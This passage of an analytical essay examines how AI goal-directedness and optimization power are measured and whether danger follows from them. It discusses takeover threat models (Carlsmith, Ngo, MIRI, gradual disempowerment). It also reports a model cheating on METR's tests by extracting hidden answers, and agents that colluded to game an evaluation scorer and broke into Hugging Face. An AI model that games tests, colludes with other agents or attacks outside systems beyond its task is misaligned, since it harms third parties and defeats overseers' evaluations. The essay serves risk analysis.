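Rajcic and Søgaard hold that any such score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. They also object to looking for goals in a system's internals. Different systems may pursue the same goal by different internal means, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. For example, an astronaut flying to the Evening Star is flying to Venus, even if she does not know they are the same. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research on mice whose brains seem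 to track progress through a task without representing a particular goal.

Every method here depends on the experimenter's choices. Everitt and colleagues chose how to divide a task into subtasks, Arghal and colleagues chose which features of the grid to decode, and Xu and Rivera chose which kind of training should count as goal-directed.

The best reply is that a score can depend on such choices and still yield testable predictions. Everitt and colleagues' scores roughly predicted which models would keep rebuilding a fallen tower, a test not used to calculate the scores. Xu and Rivera's ratings failed a comparable test when the broken taxi policies scored as high as the working ones. We therefore have much more reason to trust Everitt and colleagues' scores, although both measures depend on their observers.

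Rajcic and Søgaard accept part of this reply. They don't consider the measures fundamentally misguided, and they are open to using them as practical tools if researchers state the assumptions and keep to suitable settings. But they would prefer to watch agents in realistic simulations and look for features such as persistence. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari with a similar aim, though an evaluator still has to say what the goal is. The protocol grades how stable a system's purpose is when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to redirect it. A purely reactive system gets 0, and one that can restate its goal but is easy to redirect gets 1.

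Experiments that change a model's internal states provide a stronger reply. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave the coding model Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B lists of small programming jobs, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. They found 122 attention heads, components that bring information from earlier text to the current position, whose output encoded the next job on the list. By feeding that output into a separate run of the same model, they could get a plain-English description of the job. About 60 percent of the descriptions taken at the end of the previous line of code matched what the model did next, rising to at least 90 percent by the indentation of the new line, three tokens before the work began.

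They also copied the output into a program in a different language. In up to 96 percent of cases, the model then carried out at least part of the same job, using different code. The signal that the researchers could read therefore also changed what the model did, which the grid experiment had not shown. The figures may be somewhat too high, since another language model did the grading and gave credit for partial matches.

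The same experiments support some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections. When Sen Sharma and colleagues cut the 122 heads off from the instructions, the model could still do most of the jobs, so it had other ways to get the information it needed. Its performance fell sharply only when they cut off 250. They also propose that the model keeps rereading the instructions and comparing them with the code so far, rather than carrying a goal forward from token to token. When they changed what the heads read from the instructions halfway through a job, the model switched to a different job. In this sense, part of the goal is in the prompt rather than in the model.

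Flint's definition of optimization requires a system to persist when something unexpected gets in the way, and models of this size didn't reliably persist at their tasks. The tasks all came from the prompt, so the results are compatible with Shanahan and colleagues' view that the goals in a model's output belong to the character it is playing.

### Three time horizons for one model

An evaluator who scores only results also has to choose a target. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a person, that the model completes half the time (METR 2026). In METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended on what counted as completing a task.

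| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon in hours | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Left out of the data | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Counts as success | Over 270 | Not given |

METR defines cheating as getting a better score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. It didn't consider any of the three figures robust.

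Whether cheating counts as failure or success also affects how models rank. METR normally counts it as failure, which puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* gives the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview as at least 16 hours, so counting cheating as success would put GPT-5.6 Sol far ahead. But any figure in this range is unreliable, because only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long.

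A horizon can change by a factor of more than 20 without a similar change in the success rate. Suppose a model's success rate falls by 5 percentage points each time task length doubles and reaches 50 percent at 11 hours, which is its horizon. If counting cheating as success raises the rate by 20 points at every length, the rate reaches 50 percent four doublings later, and the horizon becomes 176 hours. If the rate fell by 10 points per doubling, the same change would move the horizon only to 44 hours.

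Optimization power depends on the target in the same way. Suppose a program would pass a hidden set of tests by default one time in 1,024, and a model passes them by copying the answer. The model scores 10 bits if the target is to pass the tests, and zero if the target is to pass them by permitted means. Behavioral measures also depend on the target, so a model that often cheats may look unreliable at solving problems as instructed but very reliable at passing tests. Everitt and colleagues' formula could give it a score above 1 for passing tests, because cheating can earn a better result than its separate abilities would predict. They interpret such a score as a sign that the experimenter has misjudged the model's capabilities, which here would mean overlooking its ability to cheat.

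Which target to use depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An evaluator deciding whether to give the model a week of programming work should count cheating as failure, while one testing whether the model could get past an automated check should count it as success. Neither figure establishes what the model was aiming at, and METR notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. METR relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

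## Whether danger follows goal-directedness, optimization power or both

None of these scores measures danger. To use one as a warning, an evaluator needs a view on whether an AI system is dangerous because of its goals, its power to produce improbable results, or only the combination of the two.

### Goals and the subgoals they bring

*AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) lists three ways in which AI systems might gain too much power over people. They might seek power to achieve something else, seek it for its own sake, or people might give it to them. Most of the argument concerns the first of these. It starts from Nick Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence, which is that some subgoals, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and improving one's own abilities, help with a very wide range of final goals. A system built to cure a disease and one built to corner the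 market in tin would both do better with more money and computers.

Ngo doesn't think this applies to every goal. In the discussion of his essay, he imagines someone who could slightly raise the chance of getting a coffee by ordering ten. Most people wouldn't think of it, because their goal is to get a coffee, not to maximize the probability of getting one. He sees no reason why an AI system couldn't treat all its goals this way.

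The risk therefore comes from systems that understand they are part of the world, consider long plans, choose among them by their outcomes, give weight to large or distant effects, work as a whole toward one plan, and adapt the plan when circumstances change. Each trait is a matter of degree. A calculator probably has none of them, while a GPS navigator has a little of the last, because it reroutes drivers around traffic. Even a system with all six might be safe if its goal were to remain subordinate to people.

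These traits concern how a system thinks, so behavioral measures detect them only indirectly. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets the maximum MEG without making a long plan. Ngo rejects purely behavioral definitions partly because practically any behavior fits some utility function, and partly because a system can try to reach a goal without taking the best actions.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building powerful AI without goals. MacDermott, who helped develop MEG, is a co-author. One part of the proposed "Scientist AI" would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system's training objective would not depend on how its answers affect the world. A forecast can still change what it predicts, as when a published election forecast sways voters,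 so users could ask about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist. Scientist AI could also check the plans of AI agents and block any action too likely to cause harm.

Ngo's essay gives this proposal some support. He argues that agency is a set of abilities that training has to select for, and that intelligence alone won't produce it. The human visual system does very useful processing without being very goal-directed. But he expects economic pressure to favor agentic systems, because they can find ways of doing a job that nobody trained them to use.

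### Selection without a mind

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes a dangerous machine called the Outcome Pump, which uses a tiny time machine to reset time unless a chosen outcome occurs. It isn't sentient and makes no plans. A user whose mother is in a burning building sets it to favor outcomes in which she is far from the building's center. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

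The danger of a wish depends on how many bits of selection it requires. Suppose that by default firefighters would rescue the mother one time in ten, and an explosion would throw her out of the building one time in a million. If the user asks only for her to be outside within the hour, the pump supplies 3.3 bits, and an explosion causes about one success in 100,000. As with a quantilizer, weak selection can't make a very rare harm common. If the user asks for her to be 100 meters away within five seconds, the explosion may be the only outcome that qualifies. If so, the pump supplies 20 bits, and she is certain to die.

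In 2024 Yudkowsky added a note saying that the example isn't about AI and that his point was how much information it takes to specify human values. The story therefore supports the claim that a mindless process can be dangerous when its target leaves something out, but it doesn't show whether AI systems resemble the pump.

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* argues that a plan, though only a list of actions, can be dangerous even if whoever starts it means no harm. It asks readers to imagine a plan drawn at random, with weights that depend on length, from all possible plans that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as inventing software that emulates a human brain at high speed. It says that carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone, because most plans that succeed at something so hard also gather resources and remove possible threats.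 In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a participant called John similarly thinks the problem lies in the difficulty of the search, and that people are wrong to look for it in the AI that decides.

The argument depends on how closely the plans of real AI systems resemble a random draw from all possible plans. A chess program finds winning plans that no person would find, but none involves seizing computers, because they consist only of moves on the board. MIRI accepts that programs like AlphaGo have this limit, and its argument concerns systems that reason about the physical world. A system that learned from human plans wouldn't draw evenly from all possible plans either. MIRI expects this to reduce the danger only a little, because a system that could do very hard tasks by imitation would probably work very differently from a person. This is a prediction, and MIRI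 doesn't estimate what share of future systems' plans would be dangerous.

### Capability, planning and awareness together

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers systems with three properties:

- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
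- **Strategic awareness:** that model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

AlphaGo plans, but its model covers only the Go board, so it has no strategic awareness. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't an agentic planner if it doesn't choose its words to advance an objective. Carlsmith also excludes thermostats, bottle caps, forest fires and balls rolling downhill.

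He focuses on this combination because a system with all three properties might work against every attempt to stop it. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to avoid the cleanup. A system that doesn't seek power can do a lot of harm, but no more than its existing power allows, and it won't resist when people step in.

This is one step in a longer argument. Such systems also have to be feasible by 2070, people need strong incentives to build them, and systems that seek power in unintended ways have to be much easier to build than ones that don't. Some of these systems must then seek power with serious effects, and together they must permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith multiplied rough probabilities for these steps and put the chance of catastrophe at about 5 percent in 2021, then at more than 10 percent a year later. He thought it possible that systems with all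 three properties would never matter much, since many tasks don't seem to require those properties.

The two families of measures cover only part of his list. Outcome-based measures come closest to measuring capability, and behavioral measures come closest to measuring planning, but neither detects strategic awareness. An experimenter might find signs of it by recovering a system's world model from its choices, as Richens and Everitt do, but only if those choices depended on how much power the system would have.

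### Four test cases

In their simplest forms, the three views make these predictions:

| System | Goals are enough | Strong selection is enough | Danger needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable goal-pursuer | Dangerous | Dangerous | Dangerous |
| Incapable goal-pursuer | Dangerous | Safe | Safe |
| Epidemic | Safe | Dangerous | Safe |
| Weak tool | Safe | Safe | Safe |

A burglar who tries every door on a street but can't open any has a goal but does no damage. *Unsuccessful agents* argues that a system running a goal-pursuing algorithm is still an agent in surroundings where it can't achieve anything. If so, having a goal can't be enough to make a system dangerous, and none of the writers above says that it is. Bengio and colleagues attribute the danger to the combination of agency and superhuman capabilities, and several of their safeguards reduce capability rather than agency, for example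 by limiting what a system knows or how far ahead it can plan.

But the burglar becomes dangerous as soon as someone gives him a key, although his goal hasn't changed. Nearly all of the 10 bits for opening the vault came from access to its panel, which a system can gain overnight. Known-utility MEG wouldn't reveal this danger in advance, because it is zero for a system that does no better than chance. To find such a goal, an evaluator would have to test the system where it can succeed.

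In an epidemic where each infected person infects two others, one case leads to about a million new ones in the twentieth round. A virus has no alternatives to choose among, so its MEG is zero, like the bottle cap's. Its OP is very high if the ranking puts widespread infection at the top, because that outcome would hardly ever occur without the virus. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people, so something without goals can do serious harm.

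Carlsmith makes a narrower claim, about the permanent disempowerment of humanity. He accepts that pathogens are a closer analogy to power-seeking AI than contamination is, but says that they lack the relevant agency and intelligence. If vaccination makes 60 percent of people immune to a virus, each case that would have infected two others infects 0.8 on average, and the epidemic shrinks. The virus can't respond by sabotaging vaccine production. It can evolve, and *Discovering Agents* might count the virus and its evolution together as an agent, as it does a reflex. But evolution can't prepare for a vaccine that nobody has used yet, which is partly why people, who can plan, were able to eradicate smallpox.

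A weak tool such as a calculator is safe on all three views. Its simplicity is not what makes it safe, because a switch that opens a dam's floodgates is even simpler and can be dangerous.

A powerful system that only writes plans is the hardest case for choosing between the last two columns. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) describes a model that is trained to predict text and has no goals of its own. A user asks it for a better way to get a lot of paperclips, and it answers with a short program that would repeatedly ask the model for ideas and carry them out. Running the program could produce an agent that improves itself without limit. The model has no goal of creating an agent, but an agent is a very effective way to get paperclips. The essay concludes that the danger lies in being extremely good at general tasks, and that an agent "merely actualizes this danger".

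In the main version of the story in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, the user doesn't run the program, and nothing happens. The essay grants that harm is easier to avoid when no agent is involved, which makes its position closer to Carlsmith's than its title suggests, but it adds that a strong enough system can make an agent available to anyone. A critic in the essay's discussion called claims such as "agency is orthogonal to optimization power" clearly false on any reasonable definitions. The small decision problems partly support the critic, since OP and MEG often agreed once their baselines matched.

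Screening plans before anyone carries them out, as Bengio and colleagues suggest, would help more if dangerous plans were uncommon. Suppose a screen passes every safe plan and one in every 100 dangerous plans. If half of all plans are safe, about 1 percent of the plans that pass are dangerous. If only one in 1,000 is safe, as might follow from MIRI's argument, about ten dangerous plans pass for every safe one.

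### Harm without a single agent

Some writers think people could lose control without any AI system trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes such a process and compares it to a scenario from Critch and Russell. In that scenario, companies automate their internal work for speed, then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those deals are faster too. Eventually the automated industries can sustain an economy without people, and people die out. The paper also cites Paul Christiano's warning that machine learning will make society better at getting what it can measure, which could cause a slow catastrophe.

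Suppose that each month companies automate 5 percent of the decisions people still make. No single month's change looks alarming, but after five years people make fewer than 5 percent of the original decisions. An evaluator using behavioral measures might find that each company's system pursues its assigned task very well and that none pursues human disempowerment. An evaluator using OP could score the final result as very improbable without AI, but would find that each system made almost no difference if they scored the systems one at a time.

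Carlsmith's reasoning suggests that if the systems don't seek power, people should be able to notice the problem and reverse it. This is less convincing when companies compete, because a company that returns decisions to people may lose business to those that don't. Reversing the problem would then also require companies to agree to act together.

Another reply is that the economy as a whole might be the agent. Carlsmith allows an agentic planner to consist of many parts that don't plan, and Ngo thinks a group can have his six traits. But Ngo expects competition inside a group to make it less coherent. He also notes that humanity took over the world without a unified plan, through many people extending their own influence. By that precedent, a group can displace another species without being an agent. Carlsmith acknowledges that his picture may mislead about the role of groups. He notes that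 human abilities and values constrain today's companies in ways that wouldn't apply to fully automated ones.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while humans gradually lose power. That assumption needs a defense, because AI development relies on power grids, supply chains and investors. If gradual disempowerment damaged those, progress might stall before people lost control for good. This makes the scenarios less certain, but they still don't require a single agent with a goal. Ngo's own list included power that people give away, although he largely left that possibility out of his argument.

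### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, investigated. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were running separately and that some worked together for several days to get the evaluation's scorer to accept cheats. About 700 took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

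The outcome was clear, but investigators had to infer the agents' goal. OpenAI first reported that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR instead judged in its August report that they mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked. There is reason to treat METR's judgment as provisional, since METR and Redwood relied partly on transcripts, and noze says that 7 percent of those examined were spoofed. In the forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a reader also criticized OpenAI for giving the investigators access on restrictive terms.

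If the agents want the solutions, they should lose interest once they have them, but if they want to understand the scorer, they should carry on. An evaluator could test this in a sealed simulation by giving one group the solutions and another a full description of the scorer. If both groups lost interest, the solutions and the understanding were probably only means to a high score. *Discovering Agents* uses this kind of intervention to separate means from ends.

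Outcome-based tests of hacking ability could have shown beforehand that the agents were capable of such a break-in, but not whether they would attempt one. A score for the assigned task alone would also have missed the risk to an outside company, because harming that company was neither part of the task's target nor penalized.

Testing agents one at a time could have missed it too. Suppose a single agent would start such an attack in one run out of 1,000. An evaluator who ran it 100 times would probably see no attack. With 1,200 agents acting independently, the chance that at least one starts an attack is 70 percent, and if the agents can communicate, that agent may recruit others.

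Known-utility MEG can only test for a goal that someone has specified, and few evaluators would have listed "understand the scorer" beforehand. A search over many goals might have found something close to "get a high score by any means", but only if earlier tests had given the agents chances to cheat. The cheating that METR found in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was a warning that a model might have such a goal. But that model was public, while the agents in July were internal, and cheating on a test doesn't show that a system would attack another company in order to cheat.

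The agents had both goals and considerable ability, so all three views predict trouble, and the breach doesn't show which is right. It does bear on Ngo's condition that goals must be large-scale before they lead to dangerous subgoals, because doing well on a benchmark, or understanding its scorer, is a small goal. Ngo's view can account for this, since he says that scale also depends on how a system thinks about its goal. Someone who had to bring about world peace to put a cup on a table would normally give up on the cup. The agents that joined the attack didn't give up when pursuing the task took them outside the evaluation. At least one agent did refuse, after judging that another agent's activity was malicious, a difference that an average score for all 1,200 agents would have hidden.
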